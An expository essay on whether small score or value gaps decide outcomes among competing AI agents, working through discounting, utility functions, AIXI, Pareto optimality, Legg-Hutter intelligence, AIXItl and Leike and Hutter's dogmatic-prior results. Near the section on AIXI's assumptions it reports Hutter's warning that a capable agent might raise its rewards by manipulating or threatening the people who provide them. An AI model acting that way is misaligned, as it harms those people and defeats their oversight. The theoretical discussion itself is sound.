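# Whether small differences in performance or values decide outcomes among competing AI agents

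## Agents, scores, values and the ways they compete

Machine learning, game theory, evolutionary biology and economics all have models of agents that compete for the same resources, and they share the question of how much a small difference between competitors matters. Suppose two AI agents compete for a stock of money, computing power or customers, and one is 1% better than the other on some measure. The final split might be about 50/50, because luck or a rule about fair shares outweighs the gap. It might be 51/49, roughly matching the gap. Or the better agent might end up with everything. Predicting which of these will happen requires knowing what the 1% measures and how the agents compete.

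Small performance gaps are common among leading AI systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from the Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by human votes. In March 2026, the top models from four companies were rated 1,503 (Anthropic), 1,495 (xAI), 1,494 (Google) and 1,481 (OpenAI). The gap between first and fourth was 22 points, or 1.5% of OpenAI's rating. That percentage means very little because, as in chess, only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 0.9% without changing any model. Under the usual chess formula, a 22-point lead means winning about 53 votes in 100. Neither the percentage nor the win rate is enough to predict which company will attract the most customers. A performance gap can be a difference in scores, win rates or growth rates, and its size means little unless the measure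 is specified.

### Agent, environment, score

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), introduces it step by step. The agent sends actions to the environment, which sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can. The history is the record of everything exchanged so far.

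Legg illustrates the scheme of actions, observations and rewards with a guessing game that uses two 50-cent coins. On every turn the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and it keeps the coins if it guesses right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the time, while one that always guesses two wins a quarter of the time. The same scheme also covers chess, landing an aeroplane and writing a novel.

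A policy is the complete rule an agent uses to choose its actions. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) defines it as a function that maps a history to an action, and other authors let it return probabilities over actions. The rule has to cover every possible history, including those that never come up. For example, one agent guessing how many coins will land heads might always guess one, while another counts heads and switches its guess if the coins look biased. These are different policies, but an observer couldn't tell them apart as long as the coins look fair.

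In this framework, an agent's rivals are part of its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes how to derive one agent's "personal environment" from an environment that several agents share, by fixing the other agents' policies and averaging over whatever that agent cannot see. The personal environment responds to the agent's actions like any other environment. It changes when a rival's policy changes, so a lead over one set of opponents might not carry over to the next.

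Rewards arrive over time, and a comparison of two agents needs a rule for weighing early rewards against late ones. The usual rule is geometric discounting: each step's reward counts γ times as much as the reward of the step before, with γ somewhere below 1. The score of a policy in an environment is then

score = (1 − γ) × E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards and E is the average over everything that chance might do. The factor in front keeps the score between 0 and 1 if each reward lies between 0 and 1. Technical papers call this number "value", a word that here keeps its everyday sense of what an agent wants.

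The choice of the discount factor γ can decide which agent is better. Legg compares a steady agent, which earns 0.5 on every step, with an explorer that averages 0.1 for 90 steps while it looks for something better and then earns 1 on every step. The steady agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 steps but trails by 500 to 919 after 1,000. With discounting, the steady agent scores 0.5 whatever γ is, and the explorer scores 0.1 + 0.9γ⁹⁰, which exceeds 0.5 when γ is above about 0.991. So even though neither agent changes its behaviour, the steady agent leads by 0.50 to 0.46 at γ = 0.99 and trails by 0.50 to 0.92 at γ = 0.999.

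### From rewards to values

A reward comes from outside the agent. Theorists describe what an agent wants more generally with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history, or course of events. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, treats reward as the special case in which that number is the latest reward. Two agents differ in values when their utility functions rate the same history as better or worse.

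Researchers have long argued about whether rewards are enough to express an agent's goals. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of some received signal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that results which represent preferences as a sum of rewards typically assume that the present state contains everything relevant about the past, which may not be true in a general environment. They instead define utilities over whole histories, including histories that break off.

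One of their examples shows why the broken-off histories matter. On each step the agent picks 1 or 2 and receives that much reward, but picking 2 carries a one-half chance that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The first step's reward has weight 1/2, the second's 1/4, and so on. Always picking 1 scores 1, while always picking 2 scores only 2/3 because the interaction soon stops and everything after that counts as zero. If the agent's utility function instead adds a flat bonus of more than 1/3 for a history that stops, always picking 2 scores higher.

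### Small in one respect, large in another

Two agents can be close in score, behaviour or values. Being close in one implies little about the others, as a simple choice between two doors shows.

Legg retells an example of Hutter's in which an agent chooses between two doors. One leads to plentiful reward forever, the other leads to no reward ever, and the agent can't go back. Two policies could open different doors as their first action but otherwise agree on what to do after every possible history. If the good room gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad room gives 0, that single difference makes their scores as far apart as two agents' scores can be.

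Suppose the room behind the left door gives a reward of 1.00 per step for translating documents, and the room behind the right door gives 0.99 per step for playing chess. The scores of an agent in the left room and an agent in the right room differ by 1%, but one spends all its time translating and the other spends all its time playing chess.

As an example of a small difference in values, suppose two agents each choose between two ways of spending a research budget, A and B. One agent assigns A a utility of 0.51 and B a utility of 0.50, and the other assigns the reverse. Their values are almost the same numerically, yet they make opposite choices every time. How much this matters depends on who is judging. By its own figures, either agent loses only 0.01 when the other gets its way, but someone whose livelihood depends on A could lose that livelihood if B is chosen.

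Agents with different values can also act the same way. Suppose one agent wants to build hospitals and another wants to build casinos. If a million dollars lies behind the left door and nothing behind the right, both go left. Cases like this support the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can gain influence by any strategy open to agents with other values.

Saying that two agents have "almost the same values" requires a way to measure how much their values differ. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor measure. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 produces one that is numerically far from the original but ranks all policies in the same order. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 produces two functions that are numerically very close but rank the policies in opposite orders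 (unless the original gave the same reward to everything). They propose standardising the functions before measuring the distance, which removes differences in scale and other differences that don't affect the ranking.

### Ways of competing

The simplest form of competition is a single contest, such as a chess game or an auction for a contract, in which one agent's gain is wholly or partly the other's loss. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced the Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where AI models play strategic games head-to-head. How much a slight edge is worth in a single contest depends on how much chance affects the result and on what the loser gets to keep.

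When contests repeat, luck can average out and agents can learn. In *CATArena* (2025), agents built on language models write programs that compete in tournaments of four games, including board and card games. After each round, the agents revise their programs based on the results and the strategies they saw. An agent that starts slightly ahead may lose its lead to one that learns slightly faster, partly because the losing agent can study the winner's strategy.

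Agents can also compete without interacting. When some types in a population multiply faster than others, their share of the population grows. Biologists call this selection. Software multiplies whenever someone starts another copy of it. The relevant difference between two types is the growth advantage, which is how much faster one multiplies than the other. An agent could be better at every task tested and still have no growth advantage.

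Wealth accumulates in a similar way, with the size of the stake in place of the number of copies. In October and November 2025, the first stage of a trading tournament called Alpha Arena gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade digital assets. ForkLog (2025) reports that in the next round a "Mystery Model", a version of Grok, returned 12% on average over two weeks and made money in all four of its competitions. On 8 December it was the only model still in profit. Gains enlarge a trader's stake for the next trade and losses shrink it, so the effects of early luck carry over into later trades just as those of skill do. Two weeks of trading is far too short to tell how much of a result came from luck and how much from skill.

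Finally, users may choose among the agents. If each buyer needs only one assistant, a slight preference shared by all buyers can give one supplier the whole market, while buyers with different needs will split it. Buyers weigh more than benchmark quality, and Stanford HAI suggests that as the top models become harder to tell apart, cost, speed, reliability and specialisation may matter more for adoption. In practice these forms of competition overlap, because a company that wins users earns revenue that pays for training its next model.

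### What to ask about a gap

An agent that is 1% ahead on average may be well ahead in some situations and well behind in others, so its success depends on which situations come up. Whether Legg's steady agent or his explorer ranks higher depends on the discount factor, and a policy of opening the left door succeeds in one environment and fails in its mirror image. Measurement error may also put the wrong agent ahead. Stanford HAI cites a review in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K, and separate research suggesting that standing on the Arena partly reflects adaptation to the platform. A lead of a point or two on a test with such problems may not reliably show which agent is better.

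Small differences can also compound. If one agent produces 1% more than its rival in every period and both consume all they produce, its share of the output stays at 50.2%. Suppose instead that both reinvest, starting from equal holdings, and the better agent's holdings grow 1% per period relative to the rival's. It then has 73% of the combined holdings after 100 periods and 99.995% after 1,000.

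The calculation assumes that nothing interferes for a thousand periods, but chance, niches and rules all can. Chance can ruin a leader while its holdings are still small. A weaker agent can survive indefinitely in a niche, meaning a part of the world where it is the better agent or has no competitor. Rules can fix the shares, as a quota does, or limit what a winner may do with its winnings.

The question about signs also needs a list of situations to check. The most ambitious list in the literature contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Theorists make this exact using the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed, finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program, and Legg remarks that an ordinary computer would be its equal if it had infinite memory and never broke down.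 Meulemans and colleagues define a function as computable if some Turing machine computes it. For an environment with chance in it, the machine computes the probabilities of what happens next.

Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple an object is by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. In Legg's example, one short line of C produces an endless string of 1s, while the digits of π take a program at least ten times as long. Changing the universal machine that runs the programs changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the same for every object. No general procedure can find the exact complexity, because even after a search has found shorter and shorter programs, some very short candidate may still be running, and no general method can tell whether it will ever finish.

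The complexity of environments can be measured the same way. If one button out of 1,024 gives a reward, a description of the environment needs about ten bits to specify that button. The two-door environment and its mirror image differ by roughly one bit, even though the difference matters a great deal to the agent choosing a door. A standard way to average over all computable environments is to give each one a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity, so that every additional bit halves the weight. This weighting is a universal prior, and it favours simple environments. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, maximises expected reward under it.

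## AIXI and the sense in which it is optimal

AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that can start in any computable environment without knowing which one it is in. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds it from two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, is a method for predicting data from an unknown source. Sequential decision theory is a method for finding the best actions when an agent already knows the probabilities of their outcomes. AIXI uses Solomonoff's theory to assign those probabilities and decision theory to choose its actions.

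Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation. Theorists treat it as an upper limit on how well an agent can do when it could face any environment, and Hutter argued that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. The theorems about AIXI are weaker than that claim, because they allow it to lose to a much simpler agent in the environment the two are actually in.

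### Predicting with weighted programs

Solomonoff's theory covers prediction alone. Suppose a sequence of bits begins 010101 and a predictor has to give a probability for the next bit. Now imagine writing a program for a universal Turing machine by flipping a coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and a particular 20-bit program with a probability of about one in a million. Solomonoff's prior probability for a sequence x is the chance that the output of such a random program starts with x:

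ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output starts with x

To predict the next bit, the predictor drops every program whose output disagrees with the data so far and adds up the weights of the others. After 010101, most of the remaining weight belongs to short programs, such as one that alternates forever. A program that prints 010101 and then switches to the digits of π is longer, so it has less weight.

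This predictor learns quickly. If the shortest program for a sequence has K bits, the predictor makes at most K errors (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*). That program alone gives the sequence a prior probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ, however long the sequence gets. Each time the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole sequence at least halves, which can happen only K times before it reaches 2⁻ᴷ. If the shortest program has 100 bits, for example, the predictor makes at most 100 errors, even on an infinite sequence.

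A similar result holds when the source involves chance. The expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is at most about 0.35K plus a constant, where K is now the complexity of the true probabilities. Because this sum is finite over infinitely many steps, the differences shrink to zero.

### From predictions to actions

For an agent, the hypotheses are environments, and each one gives probabilities for observations and rewards that depend on what the agent does. AIXI combines them into a single mixture,

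ξ = Σ w_ν ν

where ν runs over the environments and w_ν is the weight of ν, conventionally the 2⁻ᴷ of the universal prior. Every weight is positive and together they add up to at most 1.

Let V(π, ν) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment ν. AIXI is the policy with the highest V(π, ξ), where ξ is the mixture. To choose an action, it considers each available action and uses the probabilities in ξ to average over the observations and rewards that might follow. It assumes that it will then choose its best next action, averages again, and so on into the future.

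AIXI needs no separate rule for learning. After a history h, Bayes' rule changes the weight of each environment to w_ν × ν(h) / ξ(h). Environments under which the history was likely gain weight, and those under which it was impossible drop to zero. AIXI's planning takes these future changes into account, so it can calculate what an experiment might be worth before performing it.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a universal agent, AIQI, that applies induction to its returns instead of modelling the environment. A return here is the reward collected over a fixed number of future steps, rounded down to one of M levels.

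### An example with two levers

Suppose there are only three possible environments, each with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.6 on every step in all of them. The right lever gives 0 in the first environment, 1 on every step in the second, and 1 or 0 with equal probability in the third. The prior weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

On the first step, the right lever's expected payment is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.375, well below the left lever's 0.6. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the best policy under the mixture still pulls the right lever. If it pays 1, that rules out the first environment. This result had a probability of 1 in the second environment and 1/2 in the third, so their weights become 2/3 and 1/3. The expected payment rises to 0.83, and the agent keeps pulling the right lever until it pays 0. If the first pull pays 0, that rules out the second environment. The weights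 of the first and third become 4/5 and 1/5, the expected payment falls to 0.1, and the agent pulls the left lever forever.

The table compares this policy with one that always pulls the left lever.

| Environment | Weight | Right lever pays | Score of the best policy under ξ | Score of always pulling left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
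| Third | 1/4 | 1 or 0, by coin flip | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.665 | 0.60 |

The policy with the lower average does better in two of the three environments, and those two have three quarters of the weight. In an environment drawn at random according to these weights, an agent with that policy would usually collect more reward than an agent with the other.

The best policy under the mixture also depends on the discount factor γ. If γ is below about 0.70, experimenting lowers the expected discounted reward, so the best policy is to pull left forever.

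### Pareto optimality and Legg-Hutter intelligence

Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that the best policy under a mixture of environments is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy scores at least as high in every environment and higher in at least one.

The proof that π_ξ is Pareto optimal starts from the fact that a policy's score in the mixture is the weighted average of its scores in the environments, V(π, ξ) = Σ w_ν V(π, ν). Suppose some π did at least as well as π_ξ in every environment and better in at least one. Since every weight is positive, its average would be higher. But π_ξ has the highest average by definition, so no such π exists. The proof holds for any set of environments and any positive weights. Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee, though, since Leike and Hutter showed that every policy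 is Pareto optimal when the set contains all computable environments.

The weighted average has a name of its own. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), proposed it as a formal definition of machine intelligence, and derived it from an ordering of agents that Hutter had introduced along with AIXI. In symbols, the Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ)

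AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises Υ, so it has the highest possible Υ, provided that the measure and the agent use the same weights. The choice of weights is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across a wide range of environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to motivate the formula.

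Hutter's name for having the highest average is "balanced Pareto optimality", because it limits how much another policy can gain in some environments without losing in others:

Σ w_ν [V(π_ξ, ν) − V(π, ν)] ≥ 0 for every policy π

In the lever example, always pulling left gains a weighted 0.035 in the first and third environments and loses a weighted 0.10 in the second.

This limit becomes very loose when the environments differ in complexity. Suppose a specialist does worse than AIXI in one environment and better in another that takes ten more bits to describe. The second environment has 1/1,024 of the first one's weight, so the specialist's gain there can be up to 1,024 times its loss. A loss of 0.001 in the simple environment would allow a gain of 1.02 in the complex one, which is more than the whole scale from 0 to 1. A real market takes far more than ten extra bits to describe, so balanced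 Pareto optimality does not rule out a trading program that beats AIXI in that market and does slightly worse in a simple environment. Hutter accepts that a policy based on a better estimate of the true environment will outperform AIXI there.

### Learning along the agent's own path

Let μ be the true environment. As AIXI acts, the score it expects for its own policy converges to the score that the policy really has from that point on:

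V(π_ξ, ξ) − V(π_ξ, μ) → 0

with both scores calculated from the current history, and with probability 1. The idea of the proof comes from Solomonoff's theory. The mixture always gives a history at least w_μ times the probability that μ gives it, so the total prediction error is finite. The agent's actions are just part of the record from which it predicts.

The result covers only the path the agent takes. Suppose the lever agent has a γ of 0.5 and is in the second environment, where the right lever always gives a reward of 1. It pulls the left lever forever, correctly expects 0.6 each time, and never discovers the better reward. A rival that tried the right lever once would receive two thirds more on every step from then on.

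Acting is also harder than predicting, for any agent. A wrong guess about the next bit reveals the right answer, because there are only two possibilities, but a wrong guess about which of 1,024 buttons gives a reward rules out only one button. Whatever order an agent tries the buttons in, there is an environment where the right one comes last, after 1,023 failures. In general, the number of errors an agent makes can grow like 2ᴷ, while the number a predictor makes grows like K.

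Hutter proved a stronger result for some sets of environments. A policy is self-optimising in a set if, as the agent's lifetime grows, its average reward approaches the best achievable average in every environment in the set. If any such policy exists for a set, the best policy under a mixture over that set is also self-optimising.

The proof compares shortfalls, meaning how far a policy's score falls below the best achievable one. The mixture policy has the smallest weighted average shortfall of any policy. Its shortfall in the true environment, multiplied by w_μ, cannot exceed that average. So

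shortfall of π_ξ in μ ≤ (1 / w_μ) × average shortfall of any other policy

If the other policy's average shortfall per step goes to zero, so does the mixture policy's. Dividing by w_μ can make this slow. For an environment with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it multiplies the upper bound by about 10³⁰.

Ergodic Markov decision processes are one set that qualifies. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the latest observation and action. "Ergodic" here means that some policy keeps returning to every situation, so no mistake is permanent. An agent with a lifetime of a million steps could act at random for the first 10,000, estimate how everything works, and then follow the best plan according to its estimates. The random phase takes up 1% of the agent's lifetime, and the agent's estimates are off by on the order of 1%. Both figures shrink as the lifetime grows.

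The set of all computable environments doesn't qualify because it contains the two-door environment and its mirror image, and no policy can open the correct door in both. The self-optimisation theorem therefore applies to agents with a narrower mixture, not to AIXI itself.

Geometric discounting can also invalidate the result. With a γ of 0.5, each step carries half of the remaining weight, so an experiment gives up as large a share of the remaining reward on step 1,000 as on step 1. If the discount instead falls as 1/k², where k is the step number, step 1,000 carries only about 0.1% of the remaining weight, and the agent becomes more willing to experiment over time.

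### AIXItl and the cost of computing

AIXI is not computable, but Leike and Hutter show that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to its intelligence score. With a γ of 0.99, everything after step 459 contributes less than 0.01 to the score, so a table of AIXI's actions for every shorter history would score within 0.01 of AIXI. If each step had only two possible observations, the table would need about 10¹³⁸ entries, and there is no general procedure for filling it in.

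Hutter's AIXItl is an attempt at an agent that a computer could run in principle. It considers every program of up to l bits that takes at most t units of time per step, and it aims to use whichever is best at the moment. A program's true score under ξ is also uncomputable, so AIXItl can't compare programs by their true scores. Hutter therefore requires each program to output an estimate of its own score along with its action, and admits only programs with a proof that they never overestimate it.

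The procedure is:

1. Before the first step, generate every string of a chosen length P and check whether it encodes a proof that some program never overstates its score under ξ.
2. Keep the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than l bits.
3. On each step, run all of them on the history so far. A program that runs out of time counts as claiming zero.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim, observe the result and return to step 3.

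Hutter proved that, after every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a proof of length P or less. The initial search takes time on the order of P² × 2ᴾ, and each later step takes on the order of t × 2ˡ. If each program took a microsecond, running all 100-bit programs one after another would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years per step, roughly three million times the age of the universe. Doubling the available computation would raise the limit on program length by one bit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same point about brute-force approximations in general, which need very rapidly growing computation for linear gains in intelligence.

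The theorem compares programs by the reward they claim, and a program may claim far less than it would earn. A chess engine might play brilliantly without anyone being able to prove much about its expected reward, and then the theorem gives no assurance that AIXItl would play as well. Hutter raises this problem and also notes that AIXItl may switch programs at any step, so one program can take over a plan that another began.

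*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, contains a theorem on the convergence of AIXItl. Wyeth and Hutter add that the convergence depends on the strength of the proof system. The choice of prior also matters. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a prior that stops AIXItl from acting at all.

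### What the theorems assume

The theorems about AIXI assume that it has unlimited computation. Hutter's example is an encrypted message that comes with the public key used to encrypt it. The rule for recovering the message is short, so AIXI needs very little information to learn it. Applying the rule means factoring an enormous number, which could take a real computer longer than anyone can wait, but that delay doesn't count against AIXI. The theorems therefore don't account for a difference in speed between two real competitors with the same data and methods.

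AIXI is also separate from its environment. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment each have working memory that the other can't reach, and they exchange only actions, observations and rewards. This excludes ordinary wear, as well as any rival that copies the agent's code, cuts its power or rewrites its memory. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs flat and then stops for good, with no chance to learn from the mistake. Rivals can be part of the environment, but only if a computer could simulate them, which rules out a second AIXI.

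Leike and Hutter assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many actions and observations. These assumptions fit a game that ends in a win or a loss, but they are a poor fit for wealth that compounds. If the reward on each step were the agent's wealth, and wealth grew by 1% per step, then with a γ of 0.999 each term in the score would be about 1.009 times the one before and the total would be infinite. Rescaling the reward can keep the total finite, but it also shrinks the difference in reward between large fortunes. An agent whose reward is W / (W + 1), where W is its wealth in millions of dollars, gets 0.999 for a billion dollars and 0.999999 for a trillion. It has almost no reason to prefer the trillion, while a competitor that wants as much money as possible strongly prefers it.

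The discount schedule is fixed in advance, and Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. He imagines an agent that earns l days of holiday for every √l consecutive days of work. If only holidays bring reward and the agent will live for 110 days, it should work for 10 days and rest for 100. An agent with a longer life should work longer before its first holiday, and one that plans for an infinite life may never take a holiday. A summable discount avoids this, but someone has to choose it. Two agents with different discounts are maximising different things, so being optimal under one schedule doesn't make AIXI optimal under the other.

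Finally, the theory assumes that rewards come from outside the agent. Hutter warned in 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its rewards by manipulating or threatening the people who provide them. The assumption also excludes competing agents that want different things from the same course of events.

### AIXI with other values

Wyeth and Hutter remove the last assumption by letting AIXI maximise any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means, roughly, that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/t if it presses on step t, with no discounting. Pressing one step later always earns more, but never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists when the utility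 function is continuous.

Their generalisation also makes explicit a choice in the usual definition of AIXI. Some programs in the mixture stop producing observations, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. These programs leave some probability unassigned, which could be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next, and they explore a cautious rule that assumes the worst continuation the model allows. When rewards can't be negative and zero is a possible reward, both interpretations give the same score.

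When zero is not a possible reward, the two readings can favour opposite actions. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that picks 1 or 2 on each step and risks a break by picking 2. If a break means death, always picking 1 scores 1 and always picking 2 scores 2/3. But the smallest reward in that environment is 1, so under the cautious rule the agent assumes it will receive at least 1 per step after a break. Always picking 2 then scores 4/3 and becomes the better policy. Two agents with the same prior, evidence and reward function could therefore make opposite choices on every step because they interpret missing predictions differently.

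## Why the optimality theorems do not rank competitors

AIXI has the highest average score under its own prior. It is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Neither property is enough to rank AIXI above other agents. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that every policy is Pareto optimal, and that any computable policy comes arbitrarily close to the highest average score under a suitable prior.

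### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Suppose a policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then some rival policy scores at least as high as π in every environment and higher in at least one. The two policies must take different actions after some history that both can reach. Let h be the first such history, and suppose it is k − 1 steps long. Leike and Hutter use it to construct an environment μ:

1. For the first k − 1 steps, μ outputs the observations and rewards recorded in h.
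2. If the agent's action on step k is the one π would take, μ pays a reward of 1 on that step and on every later step.
3. If the agent does anything else on step k, μ pays 0 from then on.

Both policies collect the same rewards up to step k. After that, π gets reward 1 at every step and the rival gets 0, so π scores higher in μ. This contradicts the assumption that the rival does at least as well in every environment. The environment μ is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store h and a single action.

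The result depends on μ being in the set of environments. In the earlier example with two levers and three environments, always pulling the right lever is not Pareto optimal, because the policy that switches to the left lever after the first 0 does equally well in the second environment and better in the other two. Adding a fourth environment changes this comparison. It pays 0 on the first step, then 1 forever if the agent pulls right on the second step and 0 forever otherwise. Always pulling right scores 0.90 there, while the other policy switches to the left lever and scores 0.

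The same construction works with the two policies swapped. If two policies ever act differently after a history both can reach, and later rewards still count, each beats the other in some computable environment. One of two real competitors might still outperform the other in every situation they will face, but Pareto optimality can't be used to determine whether it does.

### A prior that locks in a policy

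The average score does distinguish between policies, but it depends on the weights. A universal prior has to give every computable environment a positive weight, which still leaves a lot of freedom. Anyone can take a universal mixture, shrink all its weights and give most of the total weight to an environment of their choice.

Leike and Hutter use this freedom to build what they call the dogmatic prior. They start with any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent acts as π would. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays 0 and continues to pay 0 forever. The new mixture is

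ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so no observation can shift weight between them. The weight stays at 1/(1 + ε) on ν and ε/(1 + ε) on ξ, or about 99% and 1% when ε = 0.01.

If, at any step, an AIXI with this prior takes π's action and keeps following π, both parts of the mixture predict the same future, so its expected score is π's expected score under ξ. If it takes any other action, the ν part contributes 0 and the ξ part at most 1 × ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. So as long as π's expected score under ξ is above ε, π's action is the only optimal one.

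For example, suppose π always pulls the left lever, and the agent has learned that this lever pays 0.02 per step. The right lever may pay 1 per step, but with ε = 0.01 the agent never tries it, because it expects less than 0.01 from doing so. It would have a reason to consider the right lever only if it expected the left lever to pay about 0.01 or less.

Leike and Hutter give an example from sequence prediction, where each correctly predicted bit earns a reward of 1. If the policy π gets every third bit right and the rest wrong, an AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π also gets a third of the bits right. An agent that guesses at random gets half of them right and beats it. AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if it maximizes only the next reward.

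The change of prior behind this failure can be small by the usual measure, the length of a compiler, which is a program that lets one universal machine run programs written for another. For ε = 0.01, the machine that yields the dogmatic prior can run the original machine's programs with about seven extra bits. Moving Solomonoff's predictor to the new machine would raise the limit on its errors by at most seven, but the same move can determine every action AIXI takes.

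A second construction, the indifference prior, applies when the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key, and flips the agent's action on step t if the t-th bit of the key is 1. Since every key is equally likely, each action has the same chance of reaching the environment as a 0 or as a 1. Seeing the effects of earlier actions doesn't help, because each bit of the key applies to only one step. All policies therefore have the same expected score, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

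### Scores under another prior

An agent that is optimal under its own prior can perform terribly under another. Leike and Hutter prove that, for any computable policy, a suitable universal prior makes AIXI's score as close as desired to that policy's score in every environment. They choose a number of steps after which rewards barely count, then choose a prior that makes AIXI follow the policy until then.

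This result yields an AIXI with almost the lowest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence. An agent that minimises expected reward has the lowest, and computable policies can come arbitrarily close to it. An AIXI with the dogmatic prior for such a policy behaves the same way, so its average reward under the original prior is close to the minimum, even though it maximises average reward under its own prior.

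We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left, and the measure puts a weight of 0.99 on an environment where going left leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The remaining 0.01 is spread over all other environments. AIXI's intelligence by this measure is at most 0.01, while an agent that goes right and then does nothing forever scores at least 0.99. In general, any computable policy, including one that never does anything, comes within any chosen margin of the maximum under some universal prior.

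Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a similar result that he proved in 2009. For any environment, one can choose a universal machine that makes every agent's intelligence as close as one likes to half its score in that environment. If the environment is chess against a particular opponent, the most "universally intelligent" agents are those that do best against that opponent. Two people who choose different machines could therefore agree on what two agents would do in every environment and still disagree about which agent is more intelligent.

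### When a different action matters

Leike and Hutter's proofs also show how much a small difference in behaviour can change a score. Let Γₖ be the total discount weight of step k and all later steps. If two policies agree for the first k steps, their scores in any environment differ by at most

Γₖ₊₁ / Γ₁

If two agents collect the same expected rewards for the first k steps, their values can differ only because of later rewards. With geometric discounting, those rewards have a share γᵏ of the total weight, which is about 0.00004 for γ = 0.99 and k = 1,000.

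The bound depends heavily on the discount. A difference that begins after step 1,000 can change the score by up to 0.37 with a γ of 0.999, but only by up to about 0.0006 if the weights fall as 1/k².

Two agents' scores may also be nearly equal even though one agent ends up with all the resources. Suppose two agents split a market evenly for 1,000 steps, then one takes all of it and keeps it. If reward is market share and γ is 0.99, their scores from the start differ by 0.00004. Measured from step 1,001, they differ by 1, the largest possible gap.

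An early difference can be worth the entire scale, as in the choice between two doors. Leike and Hutter put almost all the weight on an environment ν of this kind, with rewards of 1 and 0:

ξ′ = 0.999ν + 0.001ξ

Any policy that starts with the right action has an intelligence above 0.999, and every other policy has an intelligence below 0.001.

Whether that first action matters depends on the weights. If ν and its mirror image each have a weight of 0.4995, both policies score about 0.5, and their scores differ by at most 0.001 even though their behaviour differs as much as before. Predicting the effect of a small difference in behaviour therefore requires knowing when the difference appears, whether the agent can undo its consequences, and how likely it is to help or hurt.

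### Learning to act well eventually

A guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior would avoid these problems. One candidate is asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every computable environment, an agent's score from its current position approaches the best score achievable from there. The strong version requires the gap between the two scores to go to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time, so an agent can keep making bad mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough.

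Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it isn't, because it may stop exploring too soon. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a simpler Bayesian agent. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the second action gives 0 forever, and it has a discount factor of 0.9.

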